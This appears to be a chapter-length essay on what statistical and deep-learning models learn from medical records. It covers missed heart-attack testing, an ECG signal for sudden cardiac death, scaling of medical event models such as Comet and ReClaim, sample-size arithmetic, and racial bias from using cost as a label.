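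The data covered 3,951 shifts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived at similar times of the day, week and year but saw teams with different testing rates. The patients were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, though those on high-testing shifts had very slightly higher predicted risks.

Among patients in the highest-risk fifth, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to health on average, so an analyst who looked only at the average would have concluded that the extra tests were a waste.

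The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. In the quarter of shifts with the most testing, 32.3% of the highest-risk patients were tested, compared with 5.8% in the quarter with the least, a difference of about 26 tests per 100 patients. If 43% of those extra tests found a blockage, as in the highest-risk fifth of tested patients, about 11 more people would be treated. To save 2.5 lives, treatment would have to prevent death within a year for more than one in five of them. Elsewhere in the paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that a stent reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter. At that rate, treatment would save 2.5 lives only if nearly all 11 people would have died within a year without it.

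Chance may have inflated the estimate, which is not much more than twice its standard error. High-testing teams may also have given better care in other ways, although Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that generally better care should have helped lower-risk patients too. The natural experiment supports the claim that doctors were missing patients who would have benefited from a test, but it gives only a rough idea of how much testing would have helped them.

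Teams that tested less were no better at choosing whom to test. Compared with teams in the highest-testing quarter of shifts, those in the lowest-testing quarter did 87% fewer tests on the lowest-risk patients and 82% fewer on the highest-risk ones. Telling doctors to do fewer tests would therefore have reduced unnecessary tests on low-risk patients but left more high-risk patients untested.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both errors again in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Of the tests in these visits, 52.6% went to patients whose risk was too low to justify them. The researchers could not repeat the checks on private information or the natural experiment, because Medicare's claims data had no ECGs, laboratory results or shift times.

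### What the doctors overlooked

To see where doctors went wrong, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of simple models with different numbers of variables. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted what the tests would find used 224. The doctors gave roughly the right weight to the 49, but made almost no use of the extra information in the larger model.

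Doctors also relied too heavily on textbook symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too little weight to old laboratory results and vital signs, which are tedious to read and not very informative individually. Kahneman and Klein would expect doctors to neglect weak cues like these in favor of strong ones such as chest pain.

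More experienced doctors seemed to be better at choosing whom to test. For each additional year since their training, doctors tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients slightly less often. The study compared different doctors, so it can't show that any of them improved, but the pattern is what one would expect if doctors learned slowly from incomplete feedback.

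The model in this study combined many facts already in patients' charts and identified patients whom doctors were overlooking. This didn't require any knowledge new to cardiology. The model was also seriously wrong about many other patients, and nobody could have told the two groups apart without knowing what later happened to them.

### Predicting sudden cardiac death

In the heart attack study, the ECG was mainly information that doctors had and the model lacked. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three colleagues later trained a model directly on ECGs, to look for signs that doctors couldn't read. They published the results in *Nature* in June 2026 as *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*.

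Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death from a heart-related cause within about an hour. It kills up to 300,000 Americans a year (Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*). An implanted defibrillator can often prevent it by shocking the heart back into a normal rhythm, but doctors have to decide in advance who should get one. They rely mainly on left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measure of how much blood the heart's main chamber pumps with each beat.

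LVEF is not a very good guide to who will die suddenly. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer says that many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the ultrasound, while most defibrillators implanted because of a low result never fire. Cardiologists can't easily learn a better rule from experience, because someone who reads an ordinary-looking ECG is unlikely to hear that the patient collapsed at home eight months later, and because such deaths are rare. In the data the team first analysed, about 1 ECG in 200 was followed by a sudden cardiac death within a year.

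The team linked more than 440,000 ECGs from a region of Sweden to death certificates. They used a standard type of neural network with 64 layers. Obermeyer told Scientific American that there was "nothing interesting" about the network and that what mattered was the data.

The team also took unusual care with the held-out data. Researchers who keep checking a model against the same test cases can unintentionally fit it to those cases. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, Obermeyer explains that the team had trained the model on 30% of the data, tested it on another 30%, and left the remaining 40% in a "lockbox" that nobody had opened. If the paper went forward, they would retrain the model on the first 60%, freeze it, and run the main analyses on the lockbox. He told the editor that he would understand if the journal reconsidered the paper because of the results.

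The lockbox held 119,541 usable ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. The final model's AUC was 0.872, according to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026). The model in the manuscript that referees first read had scored 0.837 on the earlier test data. The final model had twice as much training data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model that had merely fitted the quirks of the earlier test cases would probably have done worse.

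The model put 2.2% of the sample in a high-risk group, and 7.0% of that group died suddenly within a year. Patients with a low LVEF made up 1.9% of the sample, and 4.6% of them died suddenly within a year. Of the patients the model flagged, 86.1% did not have a known low LVEF.

That last figure makes the standard test look worse than it is, because many of these patients had never had an ultrasound. Judging by the breakdown in the review file, slightly more than half of the flagged ECGs in the earlier version came from people with no LVEF on record. A fairer comparison uses only the flagged patients who had a normal result. Their sudden death rate was 6.4%, still higher than the rate among patients with a low LVEF.

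About 93 of every 100 patients the model flagged did not die suddenly within the year. The model also missed most sudden deaths, at least in the earlier version, where its high-risk group accounted for only 20.4% of them. Patients with low LVEF accounted for 18.1%.

### Three countries and three outcomes

The team then applied the model to patients in the United States and Taiwan. This is external validation, a test of an unchanged model on data from another institution or country. The three sets of records did not contain the same outcome.

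| Country | Outcome the model had to predict | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death on a death certificate | 0.872 |
| United States | A dangerous heart rhythm in hospital records | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | A cardiac arrest caused by such a rhythm | 0.767 |

One referee called these tests "forced" because neither dataset resembled the Swedish population. The American data recorded abnormal rhythms instead of deaths, and the Taiwanese data compared selected emergency patients with controls. The referee suggested moving the tests to a supplement or dropping them. The team added warnings but kept the tests, arguing that every way of measuring sudden cardiac death has faults. Some cardiologists distrusted death certificates and found Taiwan's detailed case reviews more convincing, while those who implant defibrillators cared most about rhythms that a shock could correct.

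The team's reply is reasonable, and there is good reason to distrust death certificates. A researcher interviewed by touchCARDIO, a website for cardiologists, says that about half of all cardiac deaths are sudden but that death records label only a minority of them that way. Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*, avoided the problem by identifying cases in Portland, Oregon, as they occurred. That gave them more reliable labels but only 1,796 deaths with an earlier ECG. The Swedish team accepted some wrong labels so that it could use a whole region's records.

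If the Swedish labels were very poor, the model might have learned to recognise people likely to die of any cause. The team checked for this by testing how well it could pick out deaths that an abnormal rhythm had not caused. In the earlier version, its AUC on this task was 0.585, not much better than guessing, so the model seems to have learned something fairly specific to heart rhythm.

The same referee asked why the model predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, where it was trained. The team replied that Swedish patients are healthier and more alike, so their risks are harder to tell apart. It added that American hospitals have more reason to look for abnormal rhythms, because insurers pay more when a patient has one. If nobody was monitoring a Swedish patient's heart when the predicted rhythm occurred, the prediction would look like a mistake in the records.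 The team couldn't confirm this, because the Swedish records contained almost no information about monitoring.

A second referee asked how a hospital elsewhere would decide who was high-risk, since the team had taken the top 1.8% in each country. The team switched to a fixed cut-off, a predicted risk of about 4%, which flagged 22.6% of the American ECGs. Of that group, 10.9% had a dangerous rhythm within a year. The ranking carried over well from Sweden, but a hospital that adopted the Swedish cut-off might have to follow up more than a fifth of its ECG patients.

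### Would a defibrillator help?

People at high risk of sudden death don't necessarily benefit from a defibrillator, since they may soon die of something else. The team looked at patients who already had one. A direct comparison with other patients would be misleading, because doctors give defibrillators to people they are worried about. The analysis instead used an equation of this form:

chance of death = a + bH + cD + dHD

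H is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the patient has a defibrillator. The term d measures how far the death rate of flagged patients with defibrillators differs from the rate we would expect if we considered their risk group and their defibrillator separately.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of unflagged patients without a defibrillator die within a year, compared with 5% of unflagged patients who have one, because doctors chose sicker people. If 10% of flagged patients without a defibrillator die, we would expect the same 3-point gap, so 13% of flagged patients with one should die. If only 6% do, the analysis attributes the 7-point difference to the defibrillator, which is just over half of the expected deaths. In the published study, flagged patients with defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected.

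A referee found it odd that the results linked defibrillators to more sudden deaths but fewer deaths overall. The team replied that doctors give defibrillators to patients they expect to die suddenly, which makes the device look harmful in a count of sudden deaths alone. They added that the same method, applied to patients with a low LVEF, gave an estimate close to the results of randomised trials. This check is encouraging, but the method still assumes that doctors select flagged and unflagged patients for defibrillators in a similar way. If they chose the flagged patients who were otherwise healthiest, some of the 54.4% would be due to that choice.

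Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest centre at Cedars-Sinai and worked on the Portland model, told Scientific American that "much more research" was needed before doctors could use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer doesn't recommend implants based on the model either, but suggests using it to decide who needs further tests. Earlier detection doesn't guarantee longer lives. In randomised trials, other ECG models have found more disease without reducing deaths, according to the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

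### A sign that cardiologists had not described

A cardiologist can't tell from a risk score what is wrong with the heart. Existing methods could highlight the parts of an ECG that influenced the score, but they couldn't show how a high-risk trace differed from a low-risk one. The team trained a second, generative network to produce realistic ECGs. This network started from a low-risk patient's real trace and altered its shape step by step to raise the first model's risk score. Cardiologists could then compare the first and last traces in the series.

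Many of the changes were already familiar, such as a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal, but Scientific American reports that one had never been described in the medical literature. It appeared in aVL, one of the 12 leads that a standard ECG uses to record the heart's activity from different angles. In that lead, the end of the main spike became slurred, whereas in a low-risk trace it was sharp.

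The slurring might mean that the signal breaks up as it passes through scarred muscle. MRI scans of some of the high-risk patients showed fine, widespread scarring of a kind associated with abnormal rhythms. Obermeyer calls this link preliminary because nobody has confirmed it by examining heart tissue.

One referee was surprised that so much should depend on a single lead and asked how the others performed. The team trained 12 new models, each using only one lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the model that used all 12 leads. The aVL model was not among the best; aVL was just the lead where people could see the slurring most easily. The team also reduced the slurring to two simple measurements of how abruptly the trace changes. In aVL, each measurement had an AUC of only 0.58.

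A cardiologist who learned to spot the slurring would therefore gain only a small part of the model's advantage, most of which still lies in patterns that nobody has managed to describe. Another referee asked whether the slurring was just a sign of left anterior fascicular block, a known fault in the heart's electrical system. The team found that the slurring added separate information, about as much as the block did.

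This is stronger evidence than the heart attack study that a model can learn something no practitioner knows. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that cardiologists had studied the ECG for more than 100 years without finding this feature. Other researchers can look for the slurring in their own ECG data, but they can't yet check the full model. The team had not released the model's internal settings when the referees asked for them, because it was unsure how European privacy law would apply.

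### Other information in familiar images

ECGs also contain signs of structural heart disease, such as faulty valves and weakened muscle, which doctors normally diagnose by ultrasound. EchoNext, a model published in 2025, learned to detect these conditions from more than a million ECGs paired with ultrasound results. The ECGs came from over 230,000 patients at eight New York hospitals, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, which reports an AUC of 0.852 for the model. EchoNext outperformed cardiologists at diagnosing structural disease, according to the review of emerging tools.

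EchoNext's labels were less hidden from practitioners than the Swedish deaths were. A cardiologist often sees both a patient's ECG and the ultrasound, which provides some feedback. But no cardiologist compares a million pairs, and doctors order an ultrasound mostly when they suspect a problem. The model's advantage probably came more from the number of comparisons than from outcomes that cardiologists never saw.

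In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google showed in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists did not know this was possible. They had excellent feedback available, since they know the sex of nearly every patient they examine, but they had never practised because they had no reason to guess it from a photograph.

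## What is gained by adding more records

Practitioners can miss a small effect even when they learn how every case turned out, because it doesn't stand out among the cases one person sees. Statisticians can calculate how many cases it would take to detect the effect, and the number is often more than a practitioner sees in a career.

### How many patients a small effect takes

Suppose that 1% of people develop a certain cancer within five years, but that the figure is 1.5% among those who once complained of itching. To show that the difference is real, a researcher compares people who had the complaint with people who didn't. If the two risks are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about n people, where

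n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The term z₁ depends on how often the researcher will tolerate a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The term z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real difference, known as power, and is 0.84 for 80%. The first factor is therefore 2.8², or about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and is 0.024675 here. The squared difference between the risks is 0.005² = 0.000025. So n is 7.85 × 0.024675 / 0.000025, or about 7,700 people in each group.

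Halving the difference in risk to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Telling a risk of 1.25% from one of 1% takes about 28,000 people in each group.

The family doctor in the first section saw 5,000 different people in 35 years. If a tenth of them complained of itching, the doctor could expect 7.5 cancers among those 500 patients, compared with 5 if itching meant nothing. But even if itching meant nothing, eight or more cancers would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. At that rate of itching, a reliable test needs about 5,000 people with the complaint and 45,000 without it, which is ten careers' worth of patients. A cancer specialist is no better able to test this, because specialists see many people who have the cancer but few who itched and stayed well.

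A computer can also check thousands of complaints, but if it tests 10,000 meaningless signs at the 5% level, about 500 of them will look real. The standard remedy is to demand much stronger evidence for each sign, so that the whole search has only a 5% chance of a false alarm. That raises z₁ to about 4.56 and n to about 29,000. The researcher can thus test 10,000 times as many signs with less than four times as many patients, which is possible for a large hospital system but not for a doctor.

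### Adding up weak signs

Weak signs become useful in combination. Nobody would order a scan because a patient's risk of cancer was 1.5% instead of 1%. But if a patient has five signs, each of which independently raises the odds of cancer by half, the odds are multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and a 1% risk becomes about 7%. Real signs overlap, since one illness may cause several of them, so the true gain is usually smaller.

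Park, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, estimated the gain using data from All of Us, an American research programme combining health records with genetic tests and surveys. They trained a model for each of eight cancers, using diagnoses that doctors recorded at least a year before the cancer. Each model added up the results of many small decision trees and could use about 27,000 variables. They then compared the models with the risk factors that doctors use to decide whom to screen.

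They measured lift, the cancer rate in the high-risk group divided by the rate in the whole population. About 1% of participants carried a mutation linked to pancreatic cancer, and their lift was 4.7. The 1% whom the model ranked highest had a lift of 15.3. For breast cancer, carriers of a BRCA mutation had a lift of 5.9, compared with 21.6 for an equally large group chosen by the model. For colorectal cancer, the model only matched the rule of screening everyone from age 45. For stomach cancer, the model's lift was 4.4, lower than the 6.6 for family history, though there were too few cases to be sure which was better.

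These comparison methods were fairly weak because most of them used a single fact. A 30-year-old with a mutation counts as high-risk even if the cancer is decades away, while a list of past diagnoses roughly indicates a person's age. A good doctor would consider age, genes and family history together, and a formula that combined them would have been a harder test.

### How a medical event model works

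The cancer models each predict one disease from a list of variables. A medical event model instead learns to continue a patient's record, much as the chess models described earlier learned to continue a game. Researchers can then use one set of simulated continuations to answer many different questions. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of such models that Epic (2026) now calls Curiosity. The team, from Epic, Microsoft and Yale, trained the models on part of Cosmos, Epic's pooled hospital data. The training and test data covered 118 million patients and 115 billion events between January 2012 and April 2025.

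The first step is to turn each record into a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens represent diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, procedures, types of visit and the time between these events. The 115 billion events became 151 billion tokens. Laboratory results are grouped into bands, so small changes within a band are lost. The model can also process only 8,192 tokens at a time, and many patients have longer histories.

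In training, the model receives the start of a record and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The average penalty is called the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to minimize the loss.

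To make a forecast, the model takes a patient's real history and draws the next event at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. It adds that event to the history, draws another, and continues until, say, two simulated years have passed. It repeats this many times from the same real history. If a heart attack occurs in 6 of 60 simulated futures, the forecast risk of a heart attack in those two years is 10%.

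Next-event training mixes decision labels, such as prescriptions, with outcome labels, such as deaths and laboratory results. The simulated futures therefore describe what tends to happen to similar patients under the care they usually receive, not what would happen if a doctor did something unusual.

Simulation also adds random error, which can hide a small difference in risk that a model has learned from 100 million records. Waxler and colleagues used 60 simulated futures per patient to predict the first occurrence of six diseases, each of which affected fewer than 1.5% of the patients within two years. A patient whose true risk is 1% has a 55% chance of not getting the disease in any of 60 simulations, and a patient whose risk is 1.5% has a 40% chance, so both will often receive a forecast of zero. Telling them apart reliably would take about 7,700 simulations each, by the same formula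 that applies to real patients.

### How well the simulations predict

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks. For comparison, they trained separate models for each task: a regression, a set of decision trees, and a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots and in Comet. Comet had no special training for any task, but its largest version matched or beat the best of these models on most of them. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home, it had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model trained for that task.

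It did better on most of the tasks on complications of diabetes, and on four of five on sudden worsening of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack. On first occurrences of the six uncommon diseases, its AUC was higher for only one, but it did better on all six by a measure that gives more weight to how many of the flagged patients have the disease.

Comet did most clearly worse than the models trained for a single task on patients who were changing treatment for high cholesterol or other blood fats. The single-task models were better at predicting every later diagnosis in this group, including heart attacks and strokes. Comet still did reasonably well in absolute terms, with an AUC of 0.93 for chronic heart failure within a year. Waxler and colleagues could not explain why the single-task models did better.

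Waxler and colleagues also tested Comet on diagnoses that doctors often make late. Among patients who turned out to have each of nine diseases of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, Comet flagged the correct disease more often than any other. For acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, its AUC was hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis. For slower diseases, it flagged many patients weeks before diagnosis. They caution that doctors may already have been investigating some of these patients, in which case Comet's predictions were partly based on tests the doctors had ordered because they suspected the disease.

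Epic plans to show clinicians summaries of the simulations. According to Epic's *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, each use will need its own evaluation first, and researchers at participating organisations could start exploring the model in February 2026.

### Larger models and more patients

Developers of language models rely on scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters, more data and more computation. Waxler and colleagues looked for similar laws in medical records. They trained many small models and found the best size for each of four computing budgets. If C is the amount of computation, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D were

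N = A × C^0.520 and D = B × C^0.512

where A and B are constants. With ten times as much computation, both should grow a little more than threefold. The exponents are close to those for ordinary text, but medical records need far more data for a model of a given size, about 1,000 tokens per parameter.

At that ratio, the 136 billion tokens in Comet's training data would suit a model of about 136 million parameters if it trained on each record once. The three Comet models have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, so it must have gone through the data about 12 times. Performance improved with each increase in size, and on most tasks the gains had not levelled off. But the last gain came from training a larger model repeatedly on the same patients' records, so it doesn't show how much better it is to train on 118 million patients than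 on 10 million.

Other teams have built similar models from different records and have found that size helps less.

| Model | People in the training data | Parameters | Effect of a larger model | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Most of 118 million | 62 million to 1 billion | Steady gains on most tasks | Models trained for one task |
| ReClaim | 118 million | 140 million to 1.7 billion | Mean AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.618 | Decision trees and Delphi |
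| Delphi-2M | 403,000 | 2.2 million | Best size was about 2 million | Clinical risk scores, a blood test and another model |
| Japanese claims model | 1.6 million | 2.2 million to 101 million | Helped with diseases, but not with drugs beyond 11 million | Decision trees |

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a far smaller model trained on data from volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and tested without retraining on 1.9 million Danes. It uses a person's age at each diagnosis, along with sex, weight, smoking and drinking, to estimate a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases. A constant rate of 0.00003 a day, for example, means a risk of about 1.1% over a year. Because the model produces rates directly, it can forecast the next diagnosis without counting outcomes across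 simulated futures.

Among British participants whose data were kept out of training, Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. These scores compare people of similar age and the same sex, so the higher rate of illness in old age does not inflate them. The model predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the standard clinical scores. It predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar, even though it used a lifetime of diagnosis codes.

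When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's lives from the age of 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses were right in the first year, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, less than 14% of the model's predictions were right. Most details of an individual simulated life are therefore wrong, even where the rates across a population are accurate.

ReClaim, a model trained on American insurance claims, gives the clearest evidence on how much model size matters. The claims list diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but contain no laboratory results or notes. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well three versions of the model predicted the onset of 1,208 diseases at least a year ahead. Making the model 12 times larger raised its mean AUC by only 0.013. Training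 the largest version further on examples of who did and didn't develop each disease raised its mean AUC from 0.618 to 0.756 and improved predictions for nearly 98% of the diseases.

The second stage used much less data than the first but produced ten times the gain. A model trained to predict the next event learns mostly from what is common in a record, such as repeat prescriptions and routine visits. Outcome labels direct its training towards the rare events that matter. This might also be why Comet, which had no second stage, did worse than task-specific models on cholesterol, though nobody has tested that.

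After the extra training, ReClaim had a higher mean AUC than Delphi (0.694) and a separate set of decision trees for each disease (0.663). Its lead over the trees was largest for rare diseases, those that affect no more than 5 people in 10,000. When Ma and colleagues tested the models on data from 2023 onwards, ReClaim's mean AUC fell to 0.679 and the trees' fell to 0.504. The earlier comparison is more informative, because the trees did no better than guessing on the later data. On hospital records from Yale, ReClaim scored 0.697, only 0.020 more than Delphi.

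The best size for the Japanese model depended on what it was predicting. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) compares five sizes of a model trained to fill in missing codes in patients' histories. The researchers then trained each version on up to 1,000 labelled patients to predict two diseases (high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease) and two new prescriptions (a blood-pressure drug and a painkiller). The disease forecasts were best with 32 million to 101 million parameters, but the prescription forecasts stopped improving at 11 million, a size that took 54 hours to train instead of 232.

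Aratake and colleagues suggest that prescriptions depend more on guidelines and recent events, while diseases develop over years and are only partly recorded. This fits the difference between labels that record decisions and labels that record outcomes. Doctors who follow the same guideline are easy to imitate, so a small model soon learns what they do.

Adding more patients should help most with rare conditions, but developers sometimes lose this benefit by removing rare codes from the data. To keep training stable, Aratake and colleagues removed every code that appeared fewer than 10,000 times, which left 936 diagnoses. Their model could not learn anything about rarer diseases, no matter how many hospitals contributed data.

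A developer can also collect more about each person. *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo, a model built from 25 billion records of 7.2 million patients at one American hospital system over more than 30 years. That is about 3,500 records per patient, compared with about 970 events for Comet and 220 for ReClaim, although the three teams count in different units. Apollo's 28 types of data include images and written notes, which insurance claims lack. Its developers set aside 1.4 million patients for testing and created 322 tasks, including predicting new diseases up to five years ahead, responses to treatment and side effects. Since one blood test beat Delphi-2M at predicting diabetes, collecting more detail about each patient may sometimes improve predictions more than adding another 100 million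 records with little detail.

### Comparisons with doctors

Nearly all these results compare one model with another. They show that a medical event model can be better than a regression or a set of decision trees, and sometimes as good as the risk scores that doctors use. They don't show that it is better than a doctor. The studies that Meehl collected compared clinicians with formulas on the same cases, but few developers of medical event models have made that kind of comparison.

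Part of the difficulty is that no doctor normally estimates each patient's risk of 1,208 diseases, so researchers would have to ask doctors for judgments they haven't practised. The models are also immature. Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* places them roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models from 2019 and 2020, and warns that doctors who treat a simulation as a prediction could overtreat some patients and miss others.

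*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) directly compared six physicians with NYUTron, an older model trained on 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The model and the physicians used the same 20 discharge summaries to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Eleven of the 20 had returned. The model identified 9 of the 11, while the median physician identified half. The model and the median physician each wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who had not returned.

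This is weak evidence because, with 11 patients, a score of 9 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 48% to 98%, so the model might be no better than the median physician. More than half of the patients in the sample had returned, compared with about 11% in the hospital's ordinary records, so a physician who expected the usual rate would have answered "yes" too rarely. The physicians also had to judge from the summary alone, without the private information they would have had about their own patients.

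The 20 cases came from the same years as the training data, which probably helped the model. Its AUC was 0.841 on a large sample from those years but 0.802 on later cases. A more convincing test would use several hundred recent patients and ask the doctors who treated them to give a probability instead of a yes or no.

Doctors and models are easier to compare directly when the task is to read a single image or trace, as EchoNext does with ECGs, because both then have the same information.

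### Private records against public text

Hospitals could avoid building their own models if a general model, trained mostly on public text, had enough medical knowledge. The training data for such models includes textbooks, guidelines and published case reports, but not millions of private charts. The value of institutional records as a whole therefore depends on whether the charts add anything to the public text.

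The early evidence favoured clinical text. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), specialised clinical models with 345 million parameters did substantially better than much larger general models that were given only instructions and a few examples. In the NYUTron study, models pretrained only on non-clinical text predicted readmissions with AUCs 0.024 to 0.032 lower than NYUTron's. A model pretrained on web pages, biomedical papers and clinical notes did as well as NYUTron, so the public text did no harm.

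The same study shows that a large number of labelled cases is more useful when the model has more information about each patient. A standard model based on four facts, such as length of stay and recent emergency visits, was as good as NYUTron when both had 100 or 1,000 examples. With more examples, NYUTron kept improving but the standard model soon stopped, because a few thousand patients are enough to extract the limited information in four facts.

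*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes Lang1, a later model built by some of the same researchers. They trained it on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's notes, with 627 billion tokens of web text also available. They tested it on five tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay and rejected insurance claims, and estimating how many chronic illnesses a patient had. The test notes came from 2024, after the period covered by the training data.

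General models given no training examples did poorly on four of the five tasks, with AUCs between 0.37 and 0.72. On the fifth, predicting death in hospital, the best model reached 0.94. Perhaps an admission note shows fairly plainly that a patient is dying, and general medical knowledge is enough to recognise it. After training on labelled cases, the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat the best untrained model on every task. Its lead was only 0.017 for deaths but 0.237 for rejected claims.

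As with ReClaim, a large store of unlabelled records helped Lang1 mainly by preparing it to learn from outcomes. Before Lang1 was trained on any labelled cases, its AUC on the five tasks stayed near or below 0.5 no matter how many private notes it had been trained on, even as its reading comprehension improved. After full training, it scored 0.07 higher on readmissions than an identical network trained from scratch on the same labelled cases.

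The comparison with general models has some weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues could not see GPT-4o's internal probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers. That allows only 11 possible scores, so many patients would have tied. They also trained the largest general model, with 70 billion parameters, using a shortcut that adjusts only a small part of the network. The fairest comparison was with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model the same size as Lang1 that received the same full training. Lang1 outperformed it too, so the shortcut doesn't fully explain Lang1's advantage.

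The tasks also favour models trained on private records. Whether an insurer rejects a claim depends on its contracts, its reviewers and how the hospital writes up its cases, none of which appears in a textbook. The illness score comes from billing codes. Lang1's lead on rejected claims is evidence that it learned how one hospital and its insurers behave, which is valuable to the billing office but isn't a better understanding of disease.

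Some of what Lang1 learned applies elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues tested it on readmissions at a Boston hospital, where the version trained on New York cases had an AUC only 0.012 lower than the version trained on Boston's own. For Llama, training on the New York cases gave an AUC 0.025 higher than training on the Boston ones. That advantage largely disappeared when the team cut the New York set to the size of the Boston set, so the larger number of New York records had made up for their not being local.

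GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, the strongest general models in these tests, date from 2024 and early 2025. Their successors are far more capable and would probably extract more from each note. But without the hospital's data, they still couldn't determine how often a particular insurer rejects a particular kind of claim. A hospital can now provide this data without training a model from scratch, by training an existing general model on its labelled cases or letting one look up similar past patients. Building Lang1 cost about $180,000 in computing, which a large hospital system could afford, but the money might be better spent on collecting reliable outcomes.

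Private data should have a more lasting advantage in brain imaging, because a general model can't learn from textbooks what millions of ordinary brains look like, even if it gets better at reasoning about descriptions of scans. Brain scans are also scarce on the internet, partly because software can reconstruct a patient's face from them. NeuroVFM, a model published in 2025, was trained on 5.24 million MRI and CT scans from routine hospital care. Combined with an open language model, it wrote radiology reports that experts preferred to those of leading general models, including GPT-5.

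## When records teach the wrong lesson

The sample-size formula in the last section deals only with chance. Suppose that a model's estimate also has a fixed error, b, which comes from the way the institution produced its records. With n records, the expected squared error is roughly

b² + s²/n

where s² is the variation between individual cases. Adding records shrinks only the second term. Like the mistakes that a whole profession shares, b remains however large n gets, although the estimate looks more trustworthy because it varies less from one sample to the next.

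Even accurate records can produce a fixed error, if they measure something other than what the model's users want to know.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict what each patient's care would cost.

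A patient's medical costs depend on both how much care they need and how much of it they get. Cost can seem like a sensible label for health because sick people need more care and insurers record every payment. But if two patients each need $10,000 of treatment and one can get only $7,000 worth, a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank that patient as the healthier of the two.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

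Only a comparison of equally sick people showed that the health system spent less on Black patients. Their average costs were higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker. They had fewer outpatient visits than White patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits. Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, since those data contained the same label.

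The bias largely disappeared when Obermeyer and colleagues stopped using cost as the label, according to the journal's summary of their work. The fix required a better measure of the same patients' health, without adding patients.

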